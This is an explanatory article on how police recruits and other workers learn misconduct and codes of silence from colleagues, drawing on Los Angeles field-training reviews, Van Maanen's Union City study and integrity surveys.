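# How Workers Learn Misconduct from Colleagues in Policing, Finance and Other Occupations

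## What it means to learn rule-breaking at work

After 24 weeks at the Los Angeles police academy, recruits go on patrol with an experienced officer, who may tell them to forget everything the academy taught. For its *Review of the Los Angeles Police Department's Field Training Program* (2024), the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General surveyed officers who had recently been through this stage of training, and 74 of the 134 respondents (55.2 percent) had heard that advice or something close to it. Officers in the department were already calling it a cliché in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD Seeking to Improve Rookies' Training*. *Field Training Programs in Law Enforcement* (Jenkins, Dockstader and colleagues, 2021), a study of six American agencies, describes a version of it as a common saying.

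The advice may be innocent. A commander who reviewed the Los Angeles department's training in 1991 thought veterans gave it defensively, because they no longer knew what the academy taught. But a recruit who hears it still learns that the job has two sets of rules, the written ones and the ones experienced colleagues follow. Traders, auditors and nurses also learn two sets. Sociologists, criminologists and economists have long argued over what happens when the unwritten rules permit or require something the written ones forbid, and especially over whether workers learn misconduct from their colleagues or would have committed it anyway.

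### Terms

*Occupational socialization* is the process by which newcomers learn the skills, attitudes and norms of an occupation, mostly from people already in it. It helps them pick up unwritten rules they need, according to eCampusOntario's *Socialization of Police*, a chapter of a textbook on police ethics that also uses assembly-line workers and medical students as examples. Research cited in the chapter suggests that socialization tends to be stronger where work is dangerous and where it isolates people. Police officers believe their work is dangerous, and shift work cuts them off from others. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management*, the management scholar Edgar Schein explained that he preferred the term "organizational socialization" because he wanted to keep attention on the setting. The distinction has some bearing on misconduct,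 because officers who change departments will probably keep the norms of policing in general but may not keep those of their old station.

A *deviant norm* is a shared expectation within a work group that permits or requires conduct that the law, formal rules or the public forbid. A *tolerated violation* is a breach of a formal rule that colleagues or supervisors know about and routinely let pass. The two often occur together, but a supervisor can let a breach pass out of laziness even when no one in the group expects others to commit it.

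Field training in Los Angeles is a borderline case. Of 134 respondents, 103 said trainers had told them to follow "traditions" because they were new officers. Many described shaving their heads or not speaking unless a senior officer addressed them. Department policy prohibits hazing, and instructors at the trainers' school warn that such practices may count as hazing, but some trainers there thought them appropriate. The restriction on speaking particularly worried the Inspector General's staff because it could conflict with a new officer's duty to intervene when a colleague does wrong.

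A *peer effect* is a change in one person's behaviour caused by the behaviour of colleagues. Similarity between colleagues does not establish a peer effect. The criminologist Ryan Getty, whose research features in The Marshall Project's *One Roadblock to Police Reform* (2020), found that new officers who drew citizen complaints in their first two years were likely to have had trainers with complaint histories. The trainers may have passed something on, but trainer and trainee may also have worked the same difficult district, or a supervisor may have put similar people together. It is hard for an outsider to rule out this last explanation, because most of the agencies that Jenkins and colleagues studied had no formal method for matching trainees with trainers.

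### Four kinds of misconduct

People use "misconduct" for several kinds of conduct with different motives, and evidence about one kind may not carry over to another.

Some workers bend a rule to get the work done. A Los Angeles police field training officer told the Christopher Commission, the citizens' panel that investigated the department after the 1991 beating of Rodney King, that he routinely drew his gun when he approached "suspicious" people. Department policy allowed this only when an officer anticipated an imminent need for deadly force. He presumably thought it made his shift safer, and he gained nothing else from it.

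Other misconduct benefits the organization. Andrew Rodriguez, a Los Angeles County sheriff's deputy, testified that his trainers taught him to lie about finding a methamphetamine pipe in a suspect's pocket. A lie like that can produce an arrest that the department can count as a success. The department denied his account, but a jury believed him and awarded him $8.1 million for workplace harassment. The county appealed.

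Misconduct for personal gain can be as small as accepting free food on patrol. Concealing a colleague's misconduct, such as a partner's excessive force, is a separate act. In 1991 some academy staff in Los Angeles wanted a class on how to resist trainers who drew recruits into either kind. An officer needs no encouragement to take a free meal, but one who covers for a partner usually gains nothing directly and takes on some risk, so colleagues' influence is a natural explanation. A *code of silence* is a norm against reporting or testifying about a colleague's misconduct, backed by informal punishment.

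### How police departments train recruits

Police recruits in the United States normally start at an academy. In *State and Local Law Enforcement Training Academies and Recruits, 2022*, a federal statistical report, Buehler (2024) counted 747 academies, where about 60,000 recruits started training. The academies required an average of 806 hours of basic training. In *State and Local Law Enforcement Training Academies' Training Topics and Instructors, 2022*, Buehler (2025) reported that academies spent an average of 14 hours on ethics and integrity and 73 on firearms skills. About 89 percent of academies required field training afterwards, which averaged 503 hours where the academy oversaw it.

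During field training, the recruit patrols with a *field training officer*, an experienced officer who teaches and grades the recruit. The recruit is also on probation, when the department can dismiss a new officer more easily than it can later. The lengths of field training and probation vary a good deal between departments. Los Angeles recruits spend 24 weeks in the academy, 24 weeks in field training with a different trainer for each eight-week cycle, and then 28 looser weeks before probation ends. The Braintree Police Department's *Field Training and Evaluation Program* (2018), from a smaller department in Massachusetts, provides for about 12 weeks of field training and a one-year probation.

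The same person teaches and grades a police recruit mostly because no one else rides with the recruit. A classroom test cannot show how a recruit handles a hostile stranger at night, but the trainer watches the recruit handle such encounters all shift. Los Angeles trainers write a daily report on two incidents or tasks and rate the recruit every week in 30 subcategories. Three unsatisfactory ratings can lead to dismissal. A sergeant also writes a weekly report, and the area's commanding officer has the final say on ratings, but the trainer sees far more of the recruit than either of them.

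Police departments also intend field training to pass on a culture. The course outline for trainers in the Los Angeles Police Department's *Field Training Officer* (2023) includes reinforcing what the academy taught and lists establishing loyalty to the organization among the effects of field training. A trainer who respects the written rules can do both, but one who doesn't will have to choose between them, and that trainer also grades the recruit.

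The Los Angeles Times reported that recruits found it hard to resist their trainers, partly because of social pressure and partly because the trainers' evaluations helped determine who became a permanent employee. Los Angeles recruits may file a written response to an evaluation they think is unfair, and most respondents to the 2024 survey knew they could. But the Inspector General's staff reviewed about 1,200 weekly forms and found no responses to adverse ratings.

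The choice of trainers has also been a weak point. The Christopher Commission's staff interviewed 227 field training officers and found that the department had promoted 93 of them to the post after upholding a personnel complaint against them. In 19 cases the complaint was for excessive violence. Los Angeles recruits in 2024 spoke well of their trainers overall, but of nine statements about the program, they agreed least with the statement that it holds poorly performing trainers accountable (3.08 on a scale of 1 to 5).

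### Three explanations and what they predict

On the first account, colleagues teach misconduct. Newcomers arrive with ordinary morals, watch experienced colleagues and pick up *rationalizations*, justifications that let people break a rule and still think well of themselves. The sociologist John Van Maanen's fieldwork with police recruits in the 1970s is a standard source for this view. For *Socialization of Police Violence*, Rizer (2025) interviewed and rode along with field training officers (FTOs) in three American departments, and found that what they passed on to recruits often differed from official policy. A trainer in Montgomery told him, "If you're a violent FTO you will produce violent rookies." This was the trainer's belief, and Rizer did not measure how the rookies later behaved.

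*Selection* explains a group's conduct by who applies, is hired and stays. Milton Rokeach and colleagues, whose work the eCampusOntario chapter summarizes, argued that police recruits already share distinctive traits with experienced officers when they choose the career. In their view, socialization does little more than reinforce beliefs the recruits have long held.

The remaining explanation is that the job's incentives and pressures would lead almost anyone who held it to commit the misconduct. An impossible sales target puts the same pressure on an honest newcomer as on a cynical veteran. A policing textbook from Kendall Hunt describes a related argument that the gap between the academy's ideals and the reality of the street makes officers frustrated and then cynical. Rewards can work in the same way. In more than half of Rizer's interviews, officers named SWAT teams or other special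 units as the most prestigious jobs. An ambitious recruit could work out from this, without a trainer's help, which style of policing leads to promotion.

These explanations predict different things about the same newcomer:

| Explanation | Before entry | After entry | After a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues teach it | Newcomers behave like comparable people outside the occupation | Conduct moves towards that of close colleagues, so it differs from trainer to trainer | Conduct moves towards that of the new colleagues, perhaps slowly |
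| Selection brings it in | Newcomers already differ from comparable people | Individuals change little, though the group's average shifts as some people leave | Conduct stays much the same |
| The job produces it | Newcomers behave like comparable people outside the occupation | Conduct changes in much the same way under any trainer | Conduct changes if the new post has different pressures |

Researchers can learn something about selection by testing people before they are hired. To separate teaching from pressure, they need to compare newcomers who do the same job alongside different colleagues, ideally assigned at random.

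Transfers are harder to interpret than the table suggests. Some officers ask to move and supervisors move others after trouble, so officers who transfer are not representative of those who stay. A person may also bring a learned rationalization to the new post, where an observer meeting them for the first time would mistake it for a fixed trait. The explanations are compatible with one another. For example, a department could attract aggressive recruits, reward their aggression and then make the most aggressive ones trainers.

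### Why misconduct is hard to count

All of these tests need a measure of misconduct, and people who break rules usually try to hide it.

Citizen and staff complaints are the most common measure of misconduct, but they capture only conduct that somebody notices, objects to and thinks worth the trouble of reporting. In Los Angeles, the Inspector General's staff identified five personnel complaints about events in field training. The department judged four of them unfounded, and the fifth, about a trainer's inappropriate remark, led to a one-day suspension. Yet 16 respondents to the survey said that the traditions they had to follow amounted to hazing, which the department classes as misconduct. The complaints and the survey may not cover the same people or years, so they can't be used to calculate a reporting rate, but it seems that most of what those 16 officers considered hazing never led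 to a complaint. Complaints can also make some officers look worse than others who are equally careful, since an officer who makes many arrests in a busy district will probably draw more complaints than one at a desk.

Misconduct enters disciplinary and criminal records only when an institution decides to act on it. *Does Community Policing Matter for Police Integrity* (2016) describes two American inquiries of the 1970s, the Knapp Commission and the Pennsylvania Crime Commission, which found widespread police misconduct in places where the authorities rarely arrested or tried officers for corruption. A researcher relying on court records there would have concluded that corruption was rare.

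Officers may not disclose misconduct when asked about it directly. *Studying Police Misconduct and Police Integrity* describes a researcher whose respondents answered most questions eagerly, though none would give an example of graft or corruption in their own agency. In 1994 the criminologists Carl Klockars and Sanja Kutnjak Ivković began to develop a method that measures integrity instead. Officers read invented cases of misconduct, judge how serious they are and say whether they would report the colleague involved. Officers find these questions easier to answer honestly, but their answers are only indirect evidence of their own conduct.

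The Los Angeles survey also has this weakness. In it, 130 officers said they had not seen a trainer violate a citizen's basic rights or show racial bias. When asked whether they would have felt comfortable reporting such an incident, 112 said yes. By the review's count, 18 said no, but its percentage implies 22. The respondents were new officers answering questions from their own department's overseer. Their answers may mean that trainers behaved well, or that some officers preferred not to say.

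Some conduct is never recorded. A Miami-Dade trainer told Rizer about a handcuffed woman with mental health problems who was panicking in a patrol car while other officers looked for a reason to beat her. The trainer fastened her seat belt, and she calmed down. He told the story as a success and did not mention reporting anyone.

A code of silence makes complaints an even less reliable measure of misconduct, because it hides a larger share of misconduct in some places than in others. Officers at one imaginary station might commit 100 violations a year, with silence so strong that only 2 lead to a complaint, while officers at another commit 20, of which 10 lead to a complaint. The first station would have five times the misconduct but one-fifth of the complaints. Similarly, a trainer who teaches recruits both to use excessive force and to keep quiet about it may produce trainees with clean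 files, and a study of complaints would then miss that trainer's influence. If a department persuades its officers to start reporting one another, complaints will rise, possibly in the same year that conduct improves.

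## How police recruits learn the unofficial rules

Researchers who ride along on patrol can observe misconduct without waiting for a complaint. In 1970 John Van Maanen joined a recruit class at a big-city police academy and then watched recruits on patrol with their trainers. Later researchers in Britain, Australia and the United States followed recruits in similar ways. They agree with him on much, but not on how passively recruits learn the job's unofficial rules.

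### How Van Maanen got in

In *Police Socialization*, Van Maanen (1972) described negotiating with more than 20 urban police departments for well over a year before one accepted him. Most of the others refused without explanation. The department that accepted him, in a city he called "Union City", had well over 1,000 uniformed officers and served a metropolitan area of more than a million people.

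He participated fully in one academy class, then spent about three months in the back seat of patrol cars, watching recruits work with their field training officers. His role was partly covert. According to Talking About Organizations' *Socialization and Occupational Communities*, a podcast episode about his 1975 article on this research, the department's leaders understood what he was doing, but some of the officers and civilians he observed may not have. Covert research is controversial because people who don't know about a study can't consent to it. But it is useful for studying rule-breaking, because they also have no reason to behave better for the researcher.

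### What recruits learn at each stage

In *Observations on the making of policemen* (1972), Van Maanen divided a recruit's progress into four stages: choice, introduction, encounter and metamorphosis.

*Choice* is the decision to apply. Few men in Union City drifted into the job. Applicants had to pass a civil service examination, a background investigation, a medical, a test of strength and agility, an interview and a psychiatric examination, which together often took more than six months. Anyone still interested at the end probably wanted the job badly. Pickering (2022), a Leicestershire police constable writing about her own research in *Socialisation of student officers*, summarizes Van Maanen as saying that applicants begin to adopt police values at this stage. If so, some of the change happens before any colleague has taught the recruit anything, and it is hard to distinguish from selection.

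*Introduction* takes place at the academy. In Union City this meant 12 weeks of harsh discipline and lectures. A recruit who arrived a minute late, relaxed in his seat or walked when he should have been running could receive a demerit, which might mean an extra day of work or an evening writing a long essay on the importance of a neat appearance. The training staff mostly punished, so recruits turned to one another for help, and they got it only if they accepted a "no rat" rule that protected classmates from the department's discipline. Before they had policed anyone, recruits had therefore learned to side with colleagues and not report them, although at this stage the rule covered offences like lateness, which are far less serious to hide than a beating.

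The discipline did little to weed people out. Of the 136 recruits in the four classes Van Maanen surveyed, only three failed to graduate with their class. He thought the discipline mainly detached recruits from their old attitudes and made them identify with their fellow patrolmen. Recruits also learned that when "The Department" noticed them, it was usually to punish them.

*Encounter* begins on the street, where Union City recruits spent six weeks with a field training officer who showed them which attitudes and behaviour other patrolmen expected. In Van Maanen's account, veterans particularly wanted to know whether a recruit would back up his partner when a call turned dangerous. He argued that police behaviour changed little from one generation to the next, whatever the academy taught, because patrolmen trained patrolmen. Recruits who returned to the classroom afterwards rarely went back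 to their earlier attitudes, and most were impatient to return to "real" police work.

*Metamorphosis* is the point at which the recruit comes to think like a veteran. By the sixth month, the recruits' attitudes towards the job were already close to those of experienced colleagues. Van Maanen often heard officers advise one another to "lie low, hang loose and don't expect too much". One veteran told him there were only two things to know: forget the academy, and being first counts for nothing. "Take it easy, that's our motto," he said. More than 50 years later, Los Angeles recruits reported that they were also told to forget the academy.

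### The questionnaires

Fieldwork of this kind depends on one person's judgement of what is typical. Van Maanen could partly check his own, because he also gave questionnaires to the recruits. Each of the four classes received them once a month for five months. The classes had started at different times, so together they covered the period from a recruit's first day to his seventh month. (Van Maanen also collected answers from months eight and nine but discarded them because too few recruits had replied.)

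To measure motivation, Van Maanen first asked recruits how likely it was that working especially hard at each of seven activities, such as investigation or community relations, would bring each of five rewards: favourable responses from the community, the department, the supervisor and fellow officers, and personal satisfaction. Recruits then rated how much they wanted each reward. He multiplied expectation by value and combined the results into one score. A recruit with a low score might be lazy, but he might equally be an energetic person who had concluded that extra effort would not be rewarded.

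Scores fell significantly over the first months. The recruits still wanted the rewards about as much as before, but they no longer expected hard work to bring them. The decline was significant for all five rewards except personal satisfaction. Van Maanen also surveyed 42 patrolmen with two years' experience, and their scores were lower than the recruits' had been at any point.

In December 1970 he asked the recruits' sergeants to rate each man's performance. He then calculated how these ratings correlated with the recruits' motivation and with their commitment to the department, which he measured with statements about loyalty and willingness to make an extra effort. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures rose together perfectly, 0 that they were unrelated, and -1 that one fell as the other rose.

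| Months in the department | Recruits | Motivation and sergeant's rating | Commitment and sergeant's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 62 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 72 | -0.06 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 68 | -0.09 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 60 | -0.22 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 32 | -0.41 | 0.21 |

High expectations on the first day were associated with a better rating, but in the seventh month they were associated with a worse one. The summary by Talking About Organizations suggests this was because officers who showed initiative seemed to create more work for others and expose them to more risk. It also says supervisors preferred less motivated officers to more committed ones, which does not fit the figures above, because sergeants tended to think better of committed recruits. They seem to have liked recruits who were loyal to the department and didn't expect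 much from it.

Van Maanen also compared the sergeants' ratings with the recruits' class rank at the academy. The correlation was 0.02, so classroom performance did not predict how a sergeant would rate a recruit on patrol. This is probably the clearest sign in the data that the academy and the patrol division judged recruits by different standards. It does not show that the sergeants' standards were worse, since the academy mainly tested knowledge of subjects such as statutes and first aid.

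The reversal in the motivation column is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody received more than five monthly questionnaires, so different recruits answered on the first day and in the seventh month. The two most striking figures come from different groups of about 30 men. The response rate also fell from 90 percent in the first round to 57 percent in the last, although Van Maanen found few differences between recruits who stopped answering and those who continued.

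Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the commitment column. The sergeants may have rewarded loyalty, but recruits may equally have become loyal because their sergeants treated them well. The study did not follow a comparison group from another occupation over the same months. New employees often lose some of their initial high hopes, so a survey of trainee accountants might have found a similar fall.

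### What "lie low" means for misconduct

The advice made sense in Union City because supervisors concentrated on patrolmen's mistakes, and a man who did less made fewer of them. For example, an officer who stopped to help a stranded motorist and forgot to log it would gain nothing from the department for helping, and he might get a reprimand for the paperwork. After this had happened a few times, he might well drive past the next motorist.

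Patrolmen thought that only work that usually led to an arrest had a substantial chance of bringing rewards they valued, though it took up the smallest part of their time. They thought service and administrative work, which took up the most time, was the least likely to bring those rewards.

Lying low is not itself misconduct, and it could even reduce some kinds, because an officer who avoids stopping people has fewer chances to search them illegally or hit them. But an officer who has learned to avoid trouble will probably not report a colleague, since that is one of the most obvious ways to attract it. Where only arrests are rewarded, an officer also has a reason to break rules to make them. Van Maanen's questionnaires measured only what recruits believed about effort and reward, so these links to misconduct are inferences.

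It is also unclear how much of the lesson came from colleagues. A recruit whose supervisor punishes every mistake can work out that he should avoid attention. Van Maanen's explanation included the patrolmen's shared belief in keeping a low profile, but also four conditions of the job itself: punitive supervision, irrelevant rewards, public hostility and conflicting demands on officers. Colleagues may have told recruits early what they would have found out later. If so, removing the veterans without changing the supervisors would not have helped for long.

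### Stories, teasing and small tests

Ethnographers and police writers have described several ways that colleagues pass lessons on to recruits. The most familiar is storytelling. Harvey, in *Recruit Training*, an article for police trainers, described recruits hearing horror stories about their future training officers throughout the academy. Police Magazine's *What's It Really Like on the Street?* (2007) collected experienced officers' memories of their rookie days for new recruits to read. One of them, about an alarm call in Athens, Georgia, in 1979, has the heading "It Can Happen To You".

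Most of these stories teach recruits to be careful, but an instructor can also use one to teach something he could never put in a lesson plan. He might tell a class about the night his partner hit a prisoner and the other officers in the room all claimed to have been looking the other way. If he tells it well, the recruits laugh, and they learn that a good colleague lies to protect his partner, though no one has told them to. The eCampusOntario chapter on police socialization warns that academy stories can leave recruits confused about which kinds of loyalty are ethical, and it cites Ford's 2003 content analysis of them.

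The criminologists Clifford Shearing and Richard Ericson argued in 1991 that police officers get their feel for how to act largely from the stories they tell each other. In their view, officers improvise from these stories rather than follow a list of unwritten rules, which is one reason they find it hard to state any rules when a researcher asks. P. A. J. Waddington argued in 1999 that talk in the police canteen helps officers cope with the job but is a poor guide to what they do outside the canteen. An officer who boasts about roughing up suspects may never have done it. A researcher can therefore learn from war stories what officers admire, or at least what they find funny, but needs to watch them on patrol to learn how they behave.

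Recruits seem to want stories. Pickering interviewed ten student officers in one British force in 2021, all with less than two years' service. They said their initial training relied heavily on slides and gave too little context, and one asked instructors to show footage of officers doing the wrong thing as well as the right thing. Pickering recommended using more body-worn video in training, partly because instructors could then standardize the cases that recruits see. This might help, since a recording can't be embellished in retelling, although an instructor still has to tell recruits whether the officer acted well.

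Recruits also learn the unofficial rules through teasing. An advice article in Police Magazine tells recruits that any "hazing" tests their sense of humour more often than their heart. For veterans, this is an easy test to run. A recruit who complains about a joke might also complain about something serious, while one who takes it well has shown that he can put up with unfair treatment without involving a supervisor. The veterans may not intend this and may just think the teasing is funny. The recruit learns to keep quiet either way, which is why the Los Angeles "traditions" worried the Inspector General's staff.

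Recruits face other tests in the course of the work. One is the "no rat" rule, because every recruit who sees a classmate break a regulation has to decide what to do about it. Another is backing up a partner, which is a reasonable expectation because an officer whose partner hangs back in a fight may get hurt. But a veteran can easily extend this to backing up the partner's account of how the fight started. Van Maanen suggested that a recruit's commitment mattered to colleagues partly because it showed he was willing to share the risks of the job, which include getting into trouble.

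Trainers' grades put some pressure on recruits to follow the unofficial rules. Police Chief Magazine's *The Field Training Experience* describes trainers as challenging recruits both to learn the practical work and to assimilate into the agency's culture. A trainer who marks a recruit down for a poor attitude could have either in mind, and the recruit may not know which. In Union City, recruits' commitment was most closely related to sergeants' ratings from the third to the sixth month, during field training and just after it.

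The student officers whom Pickering interviewed called their mentor the greatest influence on their decisions. One said that training provided the pieces of a jigsaw and the tutor showed how they fitted together. Their force had recently started to give each recruit several mentors, many of them fairly new to the job. The recruits saw different ways of handling similar incidents, but they also complained of contradictory feedback. Those contradictions may limit the influence of a bad trainer, because a recruit who has heard two answers knows that the first was a matter of opinion.

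### Recruits in other departments

Nigel Fielding, a British sociologist, repeated much of Van Maanen's design in the 1980s over a longer period. He interviewed 125 recruits at regular intervals through two years of training, and also spoke to their instructors and to the constables who supervised their first postings. The recruits joined with an idealized view of policing as a social service. During training they began to notice a gap between formal and informal practice, and their first postings confirmed it. Van Maanen had found something similar in a different country with a different police system. Interviews can show that recruits know experienced constables take shortcuts, but not how often the recruits take them too.

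Allison Chappell and Lonn Lanza-Kaduce studied a Florida police academy that taught community policing, in which officers work with residents and use their own judgement. They reported in 2010 that the lessons recruits absorbed most strongly were nevertheless those that reinforced a paramilitary organization. Although the syllabus emphasized flexibility, recruits had to show obedience and solidarity in their daily routine. This complicates the idea that a cynical trainer undoes the work of an honest academy, since recruits may have learned from the way the academy operates to obey whoever is senior and stick with the group before they start patrol. The study provides less evidence about specific violations, because recruits in a classroom have few chances to commit serious ones.

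Peter Moskos got closest to police work, by joining the force he had planned to study. As a Harvard graduate student, he intended to repeat Van Maanen's study in Baltimore, but the commissioner who had approved the research left before it began, and his temporary replacement stopped it on Moskos's first day at the academy. In a two-hour meeting, the replacement asked Moskos why he didn't become a police officer for real and offered to hire him. Moskos accepted over his university department's objections. When he returned as an employee, his class applauded, and his squad leader made him do a push-up for every classmate present.

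He spent six months in the academy, which he thought recruits endured more than they learned from, and 14 months patrolling East Baltimore. The rule-bending he wrote about was mostly routine. For example, officers cleared drug corners by arresting people on minor charges such as loitering, knowing that prosecutors would usually drop the charges. Such an arrest may be technically legal, and the officer may sincerely believe that residents want the corner cleared, but it still uses arrest as punishment without a trial. A new officer would learn the practice by watching others on an ordinary shift.

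Van Maanen had described harsher conduct in a 1978 essay that drew on the same fieldwork in Union City. Patrolmen there had a crude name for people who challenged their authority, and they sometimes used force to teach them a lesson, which the officers regarded as justice. A recruit who accepted this view had learned to rationalize a beating as something the victim had brought on himself.

### How far the fieldwork supports the case

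Each of these researchers worked in one department or a small part of one country's police. Their findings agree even though they worked decades apart and under different laws, which is some evidence that the findings apply more widely. But departments decide whether to admit researchers, and most of those Van Maanen approached refused. Boston, New York and San Francisco turned Moskos down, and the two American departments that approved his project were both in places where he had family or political connections. If the departments with the most to hide are also the most likely to refuse, fieldwork will tend to understate misconduct. It could also overstate it, since a department confident enough to admit an outsider may have an unusually strong sense of its own way of doing things.

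These ethnographic studies contain plenty of evidence that recruits learn to distrust headquarters, protect classmates and ignore parts of the academy's teaching, but far less direct observation of recruits being drawn into theft, perjury or beatings. Such misconduct may be rare, officers may avoid it when an observer is in the back seat, or trainers may wait until they know a recruit better than six weeks allow. Researchers who depend on officers' trust also have reasons not to write down everything they see. Ethnography is good at showing how recruits learn these lessons, but testing whether a particular trainer made a recruit's conduct worse requires statistical studies of field training officers.

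The Australian criminologist Janet Chan raised a more basic objection, that police culture is not a fixed thing that recruits absorb. She and her colleagues followed about 150 recruits in New South Wales for two years in the 1990s, while a royal commission was exposing serious corruption in the state's police. Her recruits, too, became more cynical and thought less of their academy training over time. Borrowing from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, she distinguished the *field* (the legal, political and organizational conditions in which police work) from the *habitus* (the habits of thought and action that officers develop in response). Recruits interpret what they see in light of their own histories, and when conditions change, the same advice can lead to different conduct.

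The effect of advice like "cover yourself" can depend on the department. A recruit may learn from it to write a false report if nobody checks reports, or an unusually careful one if a royal commission has just investigated the department. The veteran who gives the advice might hold the same views in both cases.

Van Maanen's data do not show how much recruits vary in this respect. He wrote that the police system produced major changes in virtually everyone who entered it, but he reported averages for groups of recruits, which can fall sharply even if some individuals hardly change. His sergeants' ratings show that recruits in the same department did differ, since identical ratings could not have correlated with anything. Chan's argument is compatible with colleagues teaching misconduct, but it counts against the idea that recruits simply copy their trainers. It implies that two recruits with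 the same bad trainer may learn different things from him.

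## Codes of silence and how newcomers are drawn into them

A recruit who refuses to copy a trainer's misconduct still has to decide whether to report it. Many recruits keep quiet about conduct they dislike, often less because of their morals than because of how they expect colleagues and managers to react.

### How silence sustains itself

Patrol officers rely on one another for protection. In *Taking stock*, a review of research on police culture, Paoline (2003) argued that danger binds officers together and makes them wary of newcomers, who must show loyalty before they can count on the group's help. He quoted unwritten rules that the researcher Elizabeth Reuss-Ianni published in 1983, including "Don't give up another cop" and a warning not to trust a new officer until you have checked him out. The group also protects its members from supervisors, much as the academy's "no rat" rule protected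 Union City recruits over matters like lateness.

Keeping quiet about minor misconduct makes it harder to report serious misconduct later. Suppose that in his second month a recruit watches his partner shove a handcuffed man, then signs a report that leaves out the shove. Six months later the partner breaks a prisoner's jaw. An investigator will probably ask the recruit whether he had seen anything like it before, and to answer honestly he would have to admit that he signed a false report. Both officers know this, so the partner doesn't have to threaten him to keep him quiet.

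It is unclear how often this happens so early in a career. In *Police Code of Silence Facts Revealed*, a conference paper from the National Institute of Ethics, Trautman (2000) reported that officers who admitted covering for a colleague had first done so after 8.2 years on average. If that is right, many officers first take part long after training. But fewer than half of the officers he approached replied, and those who did may not have counted small omissions in their first months as covering for a colleague.

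Officers who report a colleague can expect the others to punish them. When Weisburd, Greenspan and colleagues (2000) surveyed American police for *Police Attitudes Toward Abuse of Authority*, 67.4 percent agreed that an officer who reported misconduct was likely to get the cold shoulder. Colleagues can also be slow to arrive when the officer calls for backup, which is more frightening and hard to prove, since a late car may have been stuck in traffic.

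Managers could protect officers who report misconduct, but they often have their own reasons not to. Klockars, Kutnjak Ivkovich and colleagues (2000), in *The Measurement of Police Integrity*, noted that many agencies officially prohibit free meals and small gifts while supervisors silently allow them. At such an agency, a recruit who reports a free meal is also accusing the sergeant who allowed it. Wiltshire Police Federation's *New PFEW survey exposes deep gaps in misconduct handling* (2026) reports that in a survey of 5,203 officers in England and Wales, 42 percent called the support for people who report or act as witnesses poor, and only 12 percent thought their force handled it well.

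Departments also seldom punish officers for staying silent. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shielded from Justice*, the Los Angeles police department brought 14 administrative actions in 1993 against officers who had withheld information about alleged violations, 12 in 1994, 10 in 1995, and none in 1996 by the time of the count. The department's Inspector General could not tell whether officers had become more forthcoming or the department had stopped enforcing the rule.

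### When a newcomer who dislikes misconduct stays silent

An example with invented numbers shows how these pressures combine. A recruit and several other officers see her partner punch a handcuffed prisoner. She dislikes what he did, so if she keeps quiet she loses 20 points to guilt. She loses another 40 if another witness reports the punch, because she will be disciplined for her silence. If she is the only one to report it, she loses 70, because her colleagues will shun her and may be slow to back her up. If somebody else reports it too, they share the blame and she loses only 10.

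Let *q* be the chance that at least one other witness reports. Her expected cost is then:

- if she stays silent, 20 + 40*q*
- if she reports, 70(1 − *q*) + 10*q*, which simplifies to 70 − 60*q*

| Chance that another witness reports | Cost of silence | Cost of reporting | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 64 | Stays silent |
| 30% | 32 | 52 | Stays silent |
| 50% | 40 | 40 | Could do either |
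| 70% | 48 | 28 | Reports |
| 90% | 56 | 16 | Reports |

When *q* is 10 percent, she keeps quiet, although nobody has persuaded her that punching prisoners is acceptable. She doesn't need much faith in her colleagues to decide to report. If four others saw the punch and each decides independently, *q*, the chance that at least one of them reports, reaches 50 percent when each has about a 16 percent chance of reporting.

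But the other witnesses are making the same calculation about her. If all five face the same consequences as she does, nobody reports when each expects the rest to keep quiet, and everybody reports when each is confident that somebody else will. The same five people, with the same consciences, can therefore all report or all stay silent, depending on what they expect of each other. This is one reason a code of silence can outlast the people who started it.

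If reporting would force the recruit to admit an earlier false report, which would take another 30 points from her payoff, she needs *q* to be above 80 percent before she speaks up. The threshold falls to about 23 percent if protection from management halves her loss from reporting alone. If the act is bad enough that her guilt at staying silent exceeds 70 points, she reports even when she is certain to be alone.

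Few recruits would calculate this explicitly, and the example leaves out affection for the partner and honest doubt about what happened. Still, it implies that officers should be more willing to report serious misconduct than minor misconduct, and more willing to report when they think their colleagues would too.

### What officers say they would report

In one of the first studies of police culture, the sociologist William Westley asked officers whether they would report a colleague who stole money from a man arrested for drunkenness. About three-quarters said they would not, according to the 2022 book chapter *The Pressing Need to Study the Code of Silence*.

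Klockars and colleagues used their method of invented cases with 3,235 officers in 30 American agencies. Each of the 11 cases described a colleague with five years' service and a clean record. Officers rated the seriousness of the conduct and their willingness to report it, both from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Most said they would report seven of the cases but not the four they considered least serious: running a security business off duty, taking free meals, accepting holiday gifts from merchants, and driving a drunk colleague home from a crash without reporting it.

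The researchers also compared two large city departments, one with a national reputation for integrity and one with a long history of scandal. The table gives average scores for six of the cases.

| Case | Seriousness, all agencies | Would report, all agencies | Would report, well-regarded department | Would report, scandal-prone department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free meals on the beat | 2.60 | 1.94 | 2.42 | 1.75 |
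| Covering up a colleague's drunk-driving crash | 3.03 | 2.34 | 2.67 | 2.03 |
| Punching a car thief after subduing him | 4.05 | 3.39 | 4.02 | 2.53 |
| Kickbacks from a repair shop | 4.50 | 3.95 | 4.38 | 2.71 |
| Bribe from a speeding motorist | 4.92 | 4.19 | 4.67 | 3.02 |
| Stealing a watch from a burgled shop | 4.95 | 4.54 | 4.92 | 3.36 |

Officers in the scandal-prone department knew that taking a bribe was wrong, rating its seriousness at 4.78, close to the 4.94 in the well-regarded department. Yet their willingness to report it was 1.65 points lower than in the well-regarded department, and there was no case that a majority of them said they would report. The two departments differed much more over what to do about a colleague's misconduct than over whether it was misconduct, so an ethics class that only explained why bribery is wrong would probably not have helped the scandal-prone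 department much.

The agencies were a convenience sample, with none from the West or Midwest, and some of those the researchers approached refused to take part.

Weisburd and colleagues used a better sample in their telephone survey for the Police Foundation, published by the National Institute of Justice, which reached 925 randomly selected officers in 121 departments. More than 80 percent rejected the idea that a code of silence is an essential part of the trust that good policing requires. But 52.4 percent agreed that it was not unusual for officers to turn a blind eye to colleagues' misconduct, and 61 percent disagreed that officers always report serious criminal abuses of authority. Because that statement said "always", the 61 percent could include officers who thought their colleagues reported nine out of ten such crimes.

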